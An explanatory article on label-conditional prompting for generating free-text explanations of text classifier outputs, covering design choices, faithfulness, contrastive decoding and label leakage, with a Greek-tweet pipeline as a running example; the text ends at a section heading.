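# Label-conditional explanations of text classifiers, and how to test which label they support

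## What is label-conditional prompting?

Label-conditional prompting is a way to generate written explanations for a text classifier's output. A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Many classifiers are neural networks that output only a label, without a reason. A developer can give the text and the label to a second model, called the explanation generator, and have it write a sentence explaining why that label fits. The label given to the generator is called the supplied label. It is ordinarily the predicted label, which is the one the classifier assigned to the text, whether or not it is correct.

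*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares free-text explanations with highlight explanations, which mark the input words that mattered most to a prediction. A free-text explanation can also include information that is not in the input, such as a fact about the world that connects the words to the label.

### One tweet and its explanation

An invented tweet reads, "You are a clown, minister. Resign and spare us the show." A classifier for offensive language labels it "offensive". The explanation generator receives the tweet and that label and writes, "The tweet insults the minister personally by calling him a clown."

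Researchers judge such a sentence by two standards, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two, which is dangerous because a reader may mistake a convincing explanation for a true account of the model.

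The explanation about the clown is plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on what happened inside the classifier. For *Offensive Language Identification in Greek*, Pitenis, Zampieri and Ranasinghe (2020) gathered tweets partly by searching for the Greek for "you are", because insults often consist of those words and a noun. If a classifier trained on such data learned to treat "you are" as a sign of offence, it might also label "You are a star, minister" as offensive. The explanation about the clown would still be plausible, but it would be wrong about the classifier.

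A generator can also fail in a simpler way, by writing an explanation that supports a different label from the one it was given. An explanation supports a label when its reasons count in favour of that label for that text. For example, "The tweet criticises a politician's performance, which is ordinary political speech" supports "not offensive", whatever label the generator received. A reader can check this from the tweet, the label and the explanation, without access to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also discuss the approach used here, in which a separate generator learns from written explanations, and conclude that plausibility is its dominant property and that nothing guarantees its faithfulness.

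### Which comes first, the label or the reason

A system that outputs both a label and an explanation can produce them in different orders, and the order decides whether anyone can supply a label from outside. Write *x* for the text, *y* for the label and *e* for the explanation. The system has to model p(y,e|x), the probability of a label and an explanation together, given the text. The multiplication rule of probability splits this quantity in two ways:

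p(y,e|x) = p(e|x) p(y|x,e)

p(y,e|x) = p(y|x) p(e|x,y)

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, use these formulas to compare three designs. An explain-then-predict system follows the upper line. It writes an explanation from the text alone, then uses that explanation to help choose a label. A predict-then-explain system follows the lower line. It chooses a label from the text, then writes an explanation from both. A joint model learns p(y,e|x) directly and outputs the label and explanation as one sequence. Sun still uses this grouping in 2026. Both equations hold exactly, so the designs would be interchangeable if the models were perfect. Trained models are imperfect, so what each component receives as input matters a great deal in practice.

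In an explain-then-predict system, the generator receives only the clown tweet. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) object in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that such a generator has to predict a label implicitly before it can explain anything, even though it was not trained on labels. The text-suggested label is the one a generator's explanation would support if the generator saw only the text. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that one text can have labels for several different tasks. The clown tweet is "offensive" in one scheme and "negative" in a sentiment scheme, and a generator that receives only the tweet would write the same explanation for both. They conclude that an explanation should depend on the predicted label as well as the input.

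The predict-then-explain generator, p(e|x,y), takes the label as part of its input. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) describes changing a joint model into this design as moving the label from the output sequence to the input sequence. Normally the classifier supplies the label, but a person can supply one instead, such as "not offensive", to see what the generator will write about the clown. Jang and Lukasiewicz list this as an advantage of the design and suggest using it when the classifier has little confidence in its prediction. They hold that explain-then-predict systems and joint models cannot, in principle, do the same.

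Jang and Lukasiewicz name two modified explain-then-predict systems that get around the restriction. NILE trains a separate generator for each label, which is practical with three labels but not for multiple-choice questions whose answers change every time. LIREx first picks out the words relevant to each label, and it needs training data in which people have marked those words. The restriction looks too strict for joint models. If a joint model writes the label before the explanation, every word of the explanation is conditioned on that label. Anyone who controls the decoding can therefore force the label word and let the model continue, which amounts to sampling from p(e|x,y), although ordinary use of a joint model doesn't call for this.

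### From bird photographs to sentence pairs

An early version of the method explained pictures. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write a sentence about a photograph of a bird, given the image and the species that a classifier had predicted. They write this as p(w|I,C), where *w* is the words, *I* the image and *C* the class, which is equivalent to p(e|x,y). Their dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A plain caption such as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross. An explanation of why the bird is a grebe should mention its red eye, and the species label was meant to steer the sentence towards such features.

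To find out what the label contributed, Hendricks and colleagues also built versions of the model without it. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five models wrote for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full model had the best average rank, 2.78, and the two models that received no species label had the worst, 3.11 and 3.22. The differences are small and come from only two judges. Bird species are also a favourable case for showing that a label helps, because the features that separate one species from another are easy to miss in a photograph, whereas the insult in the clown tweet is easy to see.

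Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspection, which explains how a model arrived at its output, from justification, which says how the visible evidence fits that output, and they aimed only at justification. A generator that has the label can still get a justification wrong, because it may mention features typical of the species that the bird in the photograph lacks. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) kept the generator and added a second model, a critic, that checks whether phrases such as "bird is black" match the image.

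Much of the early work on text used e-SNLI, a dataset built on about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had people write explanations for these labels and trained models on the result. In their PredictAndExplain model, each explanation begins with the label, written as a word. During training this is the correct label, and at test time it is the one the classifier has just predicted. Adding explanations barely lowered accuracy. The model labeled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for a model that did not explain. Of the first 100 test pairs, it labeled 80 correctly, and Camburu and colleagues judged only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 to be correct, with partial credit for incomplete ones.

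Their ExplainThenPredict models generated the explanation first and then the label. The best of them reached 64.27% correct explanations, but its label accuracy was lower, at 81.71%. This doesn't prove that a label in the input makes explanations worse, because the models also differed in other ways. Camburu and colleagues tuned PredictAndExplain for label accuracy and the other models for how well they fit human explanations. The best ExplainThenPredict model also had an attention mechanism, which weights individual input words, and PredictAndExplain did not.

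Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, then showed that a single general-purpose language model could produce both the label and the explanation. They put the word "explain" in front of a film review and trained the model to answer with one string, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". To evaluate the explanations, they showed raters the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. They did not present a yes as evidence of faithfulness, and in a passage that Wiegreffe and colleagues quote, they warn that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

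Joint models of this kind need training examples with both a label and an explanation, and explanations are expensive to collect. A predict-then-explain system can train its classifier on every labelled text and its generator on the few that also have explanations. In Jang and Lukasiewicz's tests on e-SNLI, with explanations for only 10% of the training pairs, the predict-then-explain system chose the right label for 90.81% of test pairs, the joint model for 87.65% and the explain-then-predict system for 83.87%. With all the explanations available, the joint model rose to 90.91%, about level with the predict-then-explain system. Predict-then-explain therefore has the greatest advantage when labels are available but explanations are scarce.

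### The Greek-tweet pipeline

In *A Multi-Task Text Classification Pipeline with Natural Language Explanations*, Mylonas, Stylianou and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain sentiment and offensiveness labels on Greek tweets, but had no human-written explanations for either. A shorter version appeared in 2025 as *A Multi-Task Text Classification Pipeline with Natural Language Explanations for Greek Tweets*. Their predict-then-explain system trains a classifier and a generator separately, and uses a third model only to write the training material.

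The sentiment data come from *Building and evaluating resources for sentiment analysis in the Greek language* (Tsakalidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) and consist of 1,640 tweets on political subjects, of which 979 are neutral, 582 negative and only 79 positive (under 5%). The offensiveness data come from Pitenis and colleagues, who collected tweets in May and June 2019, partly by searching for swear words, and had three volunteers label each one, using the majority label when they disagreed. Mylonas and colleagues used 3,345 of these tweets, 2,391 not offensive and 954 offensive. The full dataset has 4,779 tweets, but its training portion has exactly 3,345, and its count for each class differs from theirs by only one, so they seem to have re-split that portion. They divided both datasets into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

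The work then goes through three models.

1. **Meltemi writes the example explanations.** Meltemi-7B-Instruct is a Greek language model that follows written instructions. For every training and validation tweet, Mylonas and colleagues gave it two prompts in Greek. One set the format: the model would receive a text with a sentiment label, and should return a single sentence on why the text had that label and write nothing else. The other contained the tweet and its label from the dataset, and asked for the sentence. The prompts for offensiveness differed only slightly.
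2. **BART learns to imitate them.** BART is a model that turns one sequence of words into another. Its input was a composite of tweet and label in the form "{input text} has {label} label", and its target was the sentence that Meltemi had written. Mylonas and colleagues trained it in this way for 15 passes through the data. They chose the composite so that the explanations would support the label.
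3. **Greek-BERT predicts the labels at run time.** Greek-BERT is a language model pre-trained on Greek text, which Mylonas and colleagues fine-tuned as the classifier, for 15 passes on the sentiment data and 10 on the offensiveness data. When a new tweet arrives, Greek-BERT assigns a label, the label goes into the composite, and BART writes the explanation.

For the clown tweet, BART would receive the Greek equivalent of the tweet followed by "has offensive label". "Prompting" therefore means two things in this system. Meltemi is prompted in the usual sense, with an instruction that includes the label, while BART receives only a fixed pattern that it has learned to continue with an explanation. Both models receive the text and the label before they generate any of the explanation.

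The published example of Meltemi's output is an explanation of the label "neutral" for a tweet announcing the official presentation of an election candidate. Translated, the explanation is that the text presents the candidate without expressing a positive or negative opinion and is "therefore described as neutral". This reason is sound, but the explanation also names the label, so a reader could recover the label from the last word without considering the reason.

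BART learned from explanations of labels that human annotators had chosen, but at run time it has to explain whatever label Greek-BERT predicts, including the wrong ones. On the sentiment data, Greek-BERT had a balanced accuracy of 0.929, which is the share of each label's tweets that it found, averaged over the three labels. Its F1 score for "positive" was 0.583. F1 combines the share of positive tweets that the classifier found with the share of its "positive" predictions that were right. Both figures can hold only if fewer than half of the tweets it called positive were positive, so most of the "positive" predictions that BART had to explain were wrong. The offensiveness classifier was more even across labels, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866 and F1 scores of 0.91 for "not offensive" and 0.80 for "offensive".

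The label is also the only thing that passes from the classifier to the generator. BART receives no word weights, probabilities or internal states from Greek-BERT, and Meltemi generated its explanations without any input from Greek-BERT. If Greek-BERT had labelled the clown tweet "offensive" because of the words "you are", BART's input would not show this.

### Following the label and needing it

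Mylonas and colleagues included the label in the generator's input so that the explanation would support it. One question is whether the explanation tracks the label. If the supplied label is "offensive", the explanation should give reasons for "offensive", and those reasons should change when the label changes. Another question is whether the generator needed the label, or would have written much the same sentence from the tweet alone. Mylonas and colleagues hoped to answer both with one measure, human readers' ratings of how well an explanation supports some label other than the predicted one.

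An explanation can support the predicted label even if the generator ignored that label. Suppose that BART receives the clown tweet with the label "offensive" and generates an explanation that the tweet insults the minister. The explanation supports the label, but BART may have used the label or may have picked up the insult from the tweet alone. Its training could have encouraged it to ignore the label. People chose the training labels after reading the tweets, so for most tweets the text already pointed to the label, and ignoring the label would seldom have made the explanation worse. The exceptions are tweets on which annotators could reasonably disagree, because there the label settles something that the text leaves open. For the clown tweet, the two possibilities predict different explanations only when BART is given "not offensive" instead.

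## How is the label meant to shape the explanation?

An explanation generator learns to use a label only if the label helps it predict the explanations in its training data. Training raises p(e|x,y), the probability that the generator gives to each example explanation e, given the text x and the label y. Camburu and colleagues, for instance, minimised the negative log-likelihood, which adds up −log p for every word of the explanation. This loss doesn't measure whether the explanation supports the label. It falls whenever the generator gives the example's words more probability, whether the label or the text helped to predict them.

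### What the label adds to the text

Information theory puts a number on the reward for using the label. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. H(E|X) is the average uncertainty about the explanation for someone who knows the text, and H(E|X,Y) is what remains for someone who also knows the label. They are also the lowest average losses that a generator could reach without the label and with it. The difference is the conditional mutual information between explanation and label:

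I(E;Y|X) = H(E|X) − H(E|X,Y)

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(E;Y|X) also equals H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,E), which is how much the explanation reveals about the label to someone who has already read the text. It therefore cannot exceed H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label given the text. If the text determines the label, H(Y|X) is zero and so is I(E;Y|X). A generator could then ignore the label without increasing its loss.

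If every annotator would call the clown tweet "offensive", the label adds no information beyond the tweet itself. If annotators split evenly on a tweet, the label adds at most one bit, and if they split nine to one, it adds at most 0.47 bits. The words of an explanation are far more uncertain. The PredictAndExplain model of Camburu and colleagues had a perplexity of 10.58, so it was about as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among 10.58 equally likely words. That is 3.4 bits per word, or 34 bits for a ten-word explanation. One of three labels can add at most 1.58 bits for the whole explanation, even if the text gives no hint of the label.

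The zero holds for an ideal generator, but a real one may copy "offensive" from its input more reliably than it recognises a sarcastic insult. The label then lowers its loss even though the text alone determines the label. The formula also counts every word that depends on the label, including the label's own name. In the Greek-tweet pipeline, Meltemi's published example ends by calling the text "neutral". A generator trained on such sentences can achieve much of the reduction in loss by copying the label into the last clause, while drawing its reasons from the text.

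### Correct labels in training, predicted labels in use

BART learned from labels that people chose, so its training data contain few or no friendly tweets labelled "offensive". If Greek-BERT gives a friendly tweet that label at run time, the training loss has done little to constrain what BART writes, and more training data of the same kind would not help.

Camburu and colleagues scored only the explanations of correct labels, because they did not expect a correct explanation for a wrong label. That makes sense for a measure of correctness, but it excludes the pairs in which the label conflicts with the text. In one such pair that they describe, the model missed that the people in a picture were facing the camera, labelled the pair "neutral", and generated a sensible explanation for that label. The label may not have caused this, because the classifier and the explanation generator shared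 one internal representation of the pair, which may have lacked that detail.

There is some evidence on wrong predictions from a current kind of model, although the model chose its own labels. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 label film reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries and explain each label. Patil then trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks to find words that count for or against a label. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned more words that count against the predicted label. Whether those explanations failed to support DeepSeek-R1's labels depends on whose prediction Patil means. Patil's detailed definition refers to the linear classifier's predicted class. Where the linear classifier was right and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, words against the linear classifier's label could be words for DeepSeek-R1's label, in which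 case the explanations would have supported the labels DeepSeek-R1 chose.

*Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (2020) has the opposite mismatch. It treats explanations as latent variables and trains a classifier on explanations from a generator that was given the correct label. A new text has no label yet, so explanations of that quality are not available. Explanations generated without a label were often irrelevant or misleading, so the system relies partly on retrieved explanations of similar sentences.

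Unlike BART, an instruction-following model has learned from a wide range of tasks to do what a prompt asks, and "explain why this tweet is offensive" makes the label part of the request. A doubtful label is not unusual for such a model, since people often ask for arguments for a given position. The information argument doesn't apply to it directly either, because it did not learn to explain labels from these tweets.

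Still, a clear request does not guarantee support. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, studied models that judge whether a hotel or product review is truthful or deceptive. Their prompt states the model's answer and asks for the main reasons why the review is, say, deceptive. In one example GPT-4 cited the same evidence, a lot of positive language, for both answers. To measure such failures they compared how probable an explanation *e* is under the predicted label *y* and under the opposite label *y′*. Bayes' rule turns this into a change in the odds of the label:

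log [p(e|x,y) / p(e|x,y′)] = log [p(y|x,e) / p(y′|x,e)] − log [p(y|x) / p(y′|x)]

Zhao and Daumé computed the right-hand side, because a model's probability for a one-word answer is more reliable than its probability for a whole passage. Suppose a model gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.80 from the review alone, or odds of 4 to 1. An explanation that raises the probability to 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, scores log(19/4) = 1.56, and one that lowers it to 0.60 scores −0.98.

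Zhao and Daumé tested versions of Mistral, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 that they had fine-tuned to detect fake reviews. 85.6% of Mistral's explanations scored below zero, as did 75.4% of Llama-2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's. Zhao and Daumé call these explanations inconsistent, but a negative score means only that the explanation made the model less sure of its label, as the drop to 0.60 shows. The fine-tuned models were accurate, with F1 scores of 93% to 94%, and if they were also very confident, almost any added text might have lowered their confidence. Fake reviews are hard for people to detect too, because they are written to look real, so a generator has much less evidence to cite than it does when the text contains an insult.

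### A loss that compares the explanation with the prediction

A developer can add the missing check to the loss. Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, objected that the explanations from simple generators seemed independent of the predicted results. They first trained an explanation-only classifier, which guesses the label from a human-written explanation without seeing the text. While the main system trained, this classifier also read the generated explanations. The method uses three probabilities, all of them for the correct label: p_pred comes from the main classifier, which reads the text, p_gold from the human-written explanation, and p_gen from the generated one. The explanation factor adds up two gaps:

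EF = |p_gen − p_gold| + |p_gen − p_pred|

If L is the ordinary loss for labels and explanations together, the new loss for each example is L + L × EF. For the clown tweet, let the correct label be "offensive", with p_pred = 0.8 and p_gold = 0.9. The vague explanation "The tweet is about a minister" might give p_gen = 0.4. Then EF is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the loss is 1.9 L. An explanation that points out the insult might give p_gen = 0.85, which lowers EF to 0.1 and the loss to 1.1 L.

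The method ties explanations to predictions only when the predictions are right. If the main classifier wrongly predicts "not offensive", p_pred might be 0.2 while p_gold is still 0.9. Between those values, moving p_gen closer to one moves it equally far from the other, and EF stays at 0.7. EF therefore doesn't distinguish between an explanation that supports the predicted label and one that supports the correct label. The generator also never receives the predicted label. It works from the same internal representation of the text as the main classifier, so the method ties explanations to labels without label-conditional prompting.

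Liu and colleagues tested the method on product reviews from PCMag. The label was an overall rating from 1 to 5 in half steps, and the explanations were three short comments, one positive, one negative and one neutral. The factor raised accuracy on the ratings from 42.58% to 43.67%. Five crowd workers per review then compared the two systems' comments for 100 reviews and judged which were more closely related to the rating. The new system won 51.37% of the comparisons, lost 42.38% and tied 6.25%. This gain is modest, and the comparison did not test wrong labels, because Liu and colleagues chose only reviews that both systems had rated correctly.

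### One generator for each label

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) uses a separate explanation generator for each label, so the generator cannot ignore the label. Kumar and Talukdar fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, on e-SNLI sentence pairs. Each copy learned only from explanations of one label, either "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second), "contradiction" or "neutral". The prompt does not mention the label, because the choice of generator supplies it. For every new pair, all three generators write an explanation, and another model, the explanation processor, compares the three explanations and picks a label.

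This design still has a mismatch between training and use. The contradiction generator was trained only on contradictory pairs but has to explain every pair as a contradiction. At least two of the three explanations for each pair therefore support a wrong label, and the processor has to identify them as bad.

Kumar and Talukdar tried three ways of scoring the explanations. In the Independent version, the processor gives each explanation a score of its own, and the label with the highest score wins. The Aggregate version gives an explanation one score as evidence for its label and another as evidence against it. If the entailment generator writes "A dog is a cat", for example, the obvious falsehood should count towards "contradiction". The final scores are

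score(entailment) = log(exp V₁(t_e) + exp V₂(t_c))

score(contradiction) = log(exp V₁(t_c) + exp V₂(t_e))

where t_e and t_c are the explanations for entailment and contradiction, V₁ is the evidence for an explanation's claim and V₂ the evidence against it. "Neutral" receives only V₁ for its own explanation, because evidence against "neutral" doesn't favour either of the other labels. The Append version joins all three explanations into one string and lets the processor weigh them as it likes.

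When the processor was given only the explanations, it chose the right label for 84.13% of test pairs with Independent scoring, 85.29% with Aggregate and 88.11% with Append. Accuracy rose to about 91% when the processor also received the sentence pair, but it could then choose a label without using the explanations. The Append version bypassed them almost entirely, since its accuracy on the development data was 91.7% with the explanations and 91.2% after Kumar and Talukdar deleted them. Without explanations, the accuracy of the Independent and Aggregate versions fell to 33.8%, about the level of guessing, because nothing else in their input distinguishes the labels.

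Even these two versions could succeed without using the reasons. Explanations of a contradiction have a typical wording, so the processor could identify an explanation's label from its wording, then use only the sentence pair to predict whether that label was right. Kumar and Talukdar tested this by replacing each explanation with a random one for the same label from a different pair. Accuracy hardly fell, to 88.1% for Independent and 89.6% for Aggregate. They then retrained the processor with these shuffled explanations as negative examples. Independent and Aggregate were still 91.3% and 91.2% accurate with the original explanations, but only 35.3% and 31.6% accurate with shuffled ones.

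The retrained processor depends on an explanation that belongs to the pair. It may only be detecting a mismatch in topic, since a shuffled explanation usually mentions the wrong people and objects. A processor that first checked the topic and then still relied on typical wording would produce the same results. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their remedy leaves room for other biases.

Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) observed in *LIREx* that a generator tied to "contradiction" tends to write a negation, and one tied to "neutral" an expression of doubt, whether or not the result makes sense. In one of their examples, the premise describes a man playing the drums and the hypothesis is that he is playing a musical instrument. The explanation generated for "contradiction", "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument", supports its label but is false.

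In their own system, the generator receives the words marked as relevant to the label, but not the label itself. If "car" is marked in "A man sitting in a car", the explanation should be about the car, and if "sitting" is marked, it should be about sitting. The label can influence the explanation only through the choice of words, which makes it harder for the generator to rely on a stock phrase for each label.

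### Contrastive decoding

The label can also gain influence after training, when the generator chooses each word. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) began *SCOTT* with a pilot study of 100 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some background knowledge. They found that 37% did not justify the answer, and 42% gave no information beyond the question. For example, a language model asked to explain why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries wrote that the back is part of the body and "is not a fruit".

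Their remedy is to run the model twice at each step, once with the correct answer *a\** in the prompt and once with a changed answer *a′*. The changed answer is either an empty string or a wrong answer. For each candidate token *t*, which is a word or part of a word, they compute how much the correct answer raises its probability:

G(t|a\*) = log [P(t|p,q,a\*,t_<) / P(t|p,q,a′,t_<)]

Here *p* is a set of worked examples in the prompt, *q* is the question and t_< is the explanation so far. Ordinary greedy decoding picks the token with the highest log P(t|p,q,a\*,t_<). Contrastive decoding adds G to this log-probability and picks the token with the highest total.

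For the clown tweet, suppose that the generator has written "The tweet" and has to choose the next word. The supplied label is "offensive", the contrasting label is "not offensive", and the probabilities are invented:

| Next word | P with "offensive" | P with "not offensive" | G | log P + G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| criticises | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 | −1.14 |
| insults | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
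| mentions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −1.61 |

Greedy decoding would choose "criticises", which is the most likely word but suits either label. Contrastive decoding chooses "insults", because the label "offensive" makes that word ten times as likely.

This targets the quantity that ordinary training may leave near zero. When the contrast is an empty string, the values of G for a whole explanation add up to an estimate of log [p(e|x,y) / p(e|x)], whose average over texts, labels and explanations is I(E;Y|X). When the contrast is the opposite label, they add up to the left-hand side of Zhao and Daumé's formula.

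In a human evaluation, three annotators judged 100 explanations for StrategyQA from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. The score for "supports answer" was 0.48 with greedy decoding, 0.58 with the empty contrast and 0.63 with the wrong-answer contrast, so even with the wrong-answer contrast, more than a third of the explanations did not support the answer. The share that gave new information also rose, from 0.65 to 0.77 and 0.82. The annotators agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With so few explanations, the difference between the two contrasts could easily be chance, but the improvement over greedy decoding is more credible.

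Some of the explanations that annotators preferred were also poor. When asked why a dozen pickles are not good for high blood pressure, the model using the wrong-answer contrast generated the claim that people should consume 2,400 mg of sodium a day and that a dozen pickles contain about 0.5 g, which would put the pickles well within the limit. G rewards words that go with the answer, whether or not they form a good argument. It also rewards the name of the label, since few words depend on the label as strongly as "offensive" does. Because G compares ratios, it can promote a word that is very unlikely under both labels, which may be why grammaticality fell from 0.99 to 0.97. The method needs an extra model run for each token and access to the token probabilities.

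Wang and colleagues also used contrastive decoding to write explanations for wrong answers, and trained a smaller model on them to give whichever answer each explanation supported. The same approach would suit a label-conditional generator. If Meltemi wrote one explanation for each of the two offensiveness labels on every tweet, the label in BART's training data would no longer be predictable from the tweet. H(Y|X) would be one bit, and training would encourage BART to use the label. However, half of the training examples would then support wrong labels, and many of them might be no better than the explanation about the drummer.

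Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, applies the same formula in the opposite direction, to make a model's answer depend more on the reasoning it writes beforehand. The method compares the probability of each answer token with and without the reasoning, and favours tokens that the reasoning makes more likely. Yamaguchi also proves that this rule maximises the average log ratio minus a penalty for moving away from the model's ordinary probabilities. The penalty keeps the text from becoming a string of odd but distinctive words.

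Yamaguchi gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems, each paired with the reasoning from a different problem. The model still answered 43.35% correctly with ordinary decoding, evidently by working from the question, but only 27.79% with contrastive decoding. When the reasoning was correct, contrastive decoding raised accuracy slightly, from 94.93% to 95.82%. Contrastive decoding therefore made the answers depend more on the reasoning, but Yamaguchi warns that this does not make the reasoning a faithful account of what happened inside the model.

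### Training on preferences

Zhao and Daumé moved the comparison between labels from decoding into training. For each review in their training data, they sampled 80 explanations of the predicted label and ranked them by the change in odds described above. They then paired explanations from the top of the ranking with explanations from the bottom and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Unlike contrastive decoding, their approach doesn't require a second run of the model after training.

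Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the model and the dataset, but the average for Mistral on hotel reviews stayed below zero. The best explanation that Mistral had sampled for each of these reviews scored −2.1 on average, so even the preferred examples tended to weaken the label. The same fine-tuned models ranked the explanations for training and scored the results, so part of the gain may be specific to those models.

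Work from 2026 uses similar training methods but rewards explanations for reflecting how a model behaves rather than for supporting a label. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a generator to explain another model's scores. It also uses DPO, but chooses the preferred explanations by changing the scored texts and observing how the scores respond. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model is rewarded when its explanation mentions the factors that change its decision and leaves out those that do not. *Self-CTRL* (2026) and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reward explanations that let an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Suppose deleting "you are" from the clown tweet changed the classifier's label. An explanation that mentioned only the insult would then score poorly under any of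 these rewards, however well it supported "offensive".

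## How can one tell which label an explanation supports?

Any test of which label an explanation supports needs a judge to read the explanation and decide. Wang and colleagues used three annotators as judges, while Zhao and Daumé used the same models whose labels were being explained. The decision depends partly on what the judge sees besides the explanation.

| Judge | What it receives | Main risk |
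|---|---|---|
| Person rating the fit to one label | Text, explanation and that label | Agreeing with the label on display |
| Person choosing among all labels | Explanation, usually with the text, but no prediction | Labelling the text and ignoring the explanation |
| Explanation-only classifier | Explanation | Relying on wording typical of a label |
| Language model | Whatever the prompt contains | All of these, plus influence from examples or earlier scores in the prompt |

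### Showing the label or hiding it

The simplest task for people is to rate how well an explanation fits one label. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed crowd workers a question, a model's answer and an explanation, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well the explanation supported the answer. The instructions told workers to rate support even if the explanation was not literally true, and to give a low rating if it supported a different answer. Hase and colleagues then picked out some explanations that contradicted the displayed answer and discarded every response from workers who had rated these highly, which removed 298 of 1,200 responses. Carelessness probably accounts for many of these high ratings, but displaying a label also encourages readers to look for a connection to it.

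In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether an explanation justified the given answer and, if it did, how much information it added to the question and answer. The instructions warned that the answer might be wrong. An explanation that only paraphrased the answer could pass the first question and score zero on the second. The second question therefore catches empty explanations, but neither tests whether an explanation would suit another label just as well.

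Hiding the prediction and letting a judge choose from every label reveals which label an explanation supports. The judge may still need the text, because the same reason can support different labels. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park", and also why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park".

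However, a judge who sees the text can label it without using the explanation. Someone who reads the tweet calling a politician a clown, along with an explanation about the insult, will choose "offensive", but may have decided before reading the explanation. The explanation "The tweet criticises a politician's performance, which is ordinary political speech" is a better test because it supports a different label from the one the tweet suggests.

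Some explanations favour no label, so the judge needs the option of choosing none. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked people to read a model's explanation of one answer and predict how the model would answer a related question. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the related question was whether turtles can outlive sharks. Annotators disagreed about whether the explanation settled this question. Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and let annotators reply that it did not.

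Language models wrote the new questions and were instructed to choose ones that the explanation would answer. Even so, annotators could infer an answer to at most 58.7% of the questions based on StrategyQA. Without the option to say that they couldn't infer an answer, they would have had to guess on the rest.

### Explanation-only classifiers and label leakage

A program can also judge which label an explanation supports. Camburu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the label of an e-SNLI sentence pair from the human-written explanation alone, and it was right for 96.83% of the test set. In this dataset, therefore, human-written explanations nearly always reveal the label.

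The figure does not show how the explanations give away their labels. Some may offer reasons clear enough to identify the label. Others may have label leakage, which occurs when an explanation gives away its label by naming it or through telltale wording, whatever reasons it offers. For example, "The tweet is offensive because it is about a minister" leaks its label by naming it, although the reason does not support that label.

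Stock phrasing that reveals the label is harder to spot. Camburu and colleagues found that annotators often wrote "Just because [one sentence] doesn't mean [the other]" for neutral pairs, "[one sentence] implies [the other]" for entailment, and "It can either be [one] or [the other]" for contradictions. They listed such templates and had annotators rewrite the explanations that closely matched one, 11% of the dataset. An explanation could still open with "Just because" and then give a real reason, so a classifier could recognise "neutral" from those two words. Kumar and Talukdar had the same worry about NILE when they shuffled its explanations.

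The way Camburu and colleagues collected explanations may have added further clues to the label. Annotators had to highlight words and use at least half of them in their explanation, and for neutral pairs they could highlight words only in the second sentence. Explanations of neutral pairs may therefore use different words from explanations of other pairs.

Hase and colleagues measured leakage with T5, a general-purpose language model they trained to predict labels. They counted an explanation as leaking if T5 could predict the label from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, as do about 85% of those in CoS-E, a set of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

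This measure counts more than label names and stock phrases as leaks. "The tweet calls the minister a clown" would probably count, because calling someone a clown is an insult. The measure also counts lucky guesses. In the Greek offensiveness data, 71% of tweets are "not offensive". If the predictions had the same proportions, a classifier that ignored the explanations and always guessed "not offensive" would be right 71% of the time, and the measure would count those explanations as leaking.

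Hase and colleagues do not think leakage makes an explanation bad. They expect most explanations to leak, and consider an explanation's meaning more important than whether it leaks. This is convincing when the label is obvious because the reason is good. Leakage is still a problem for measurement, because a judge can identify the label without considering the reason, as with the Meltemi explanation that ended by naming its label.

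### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

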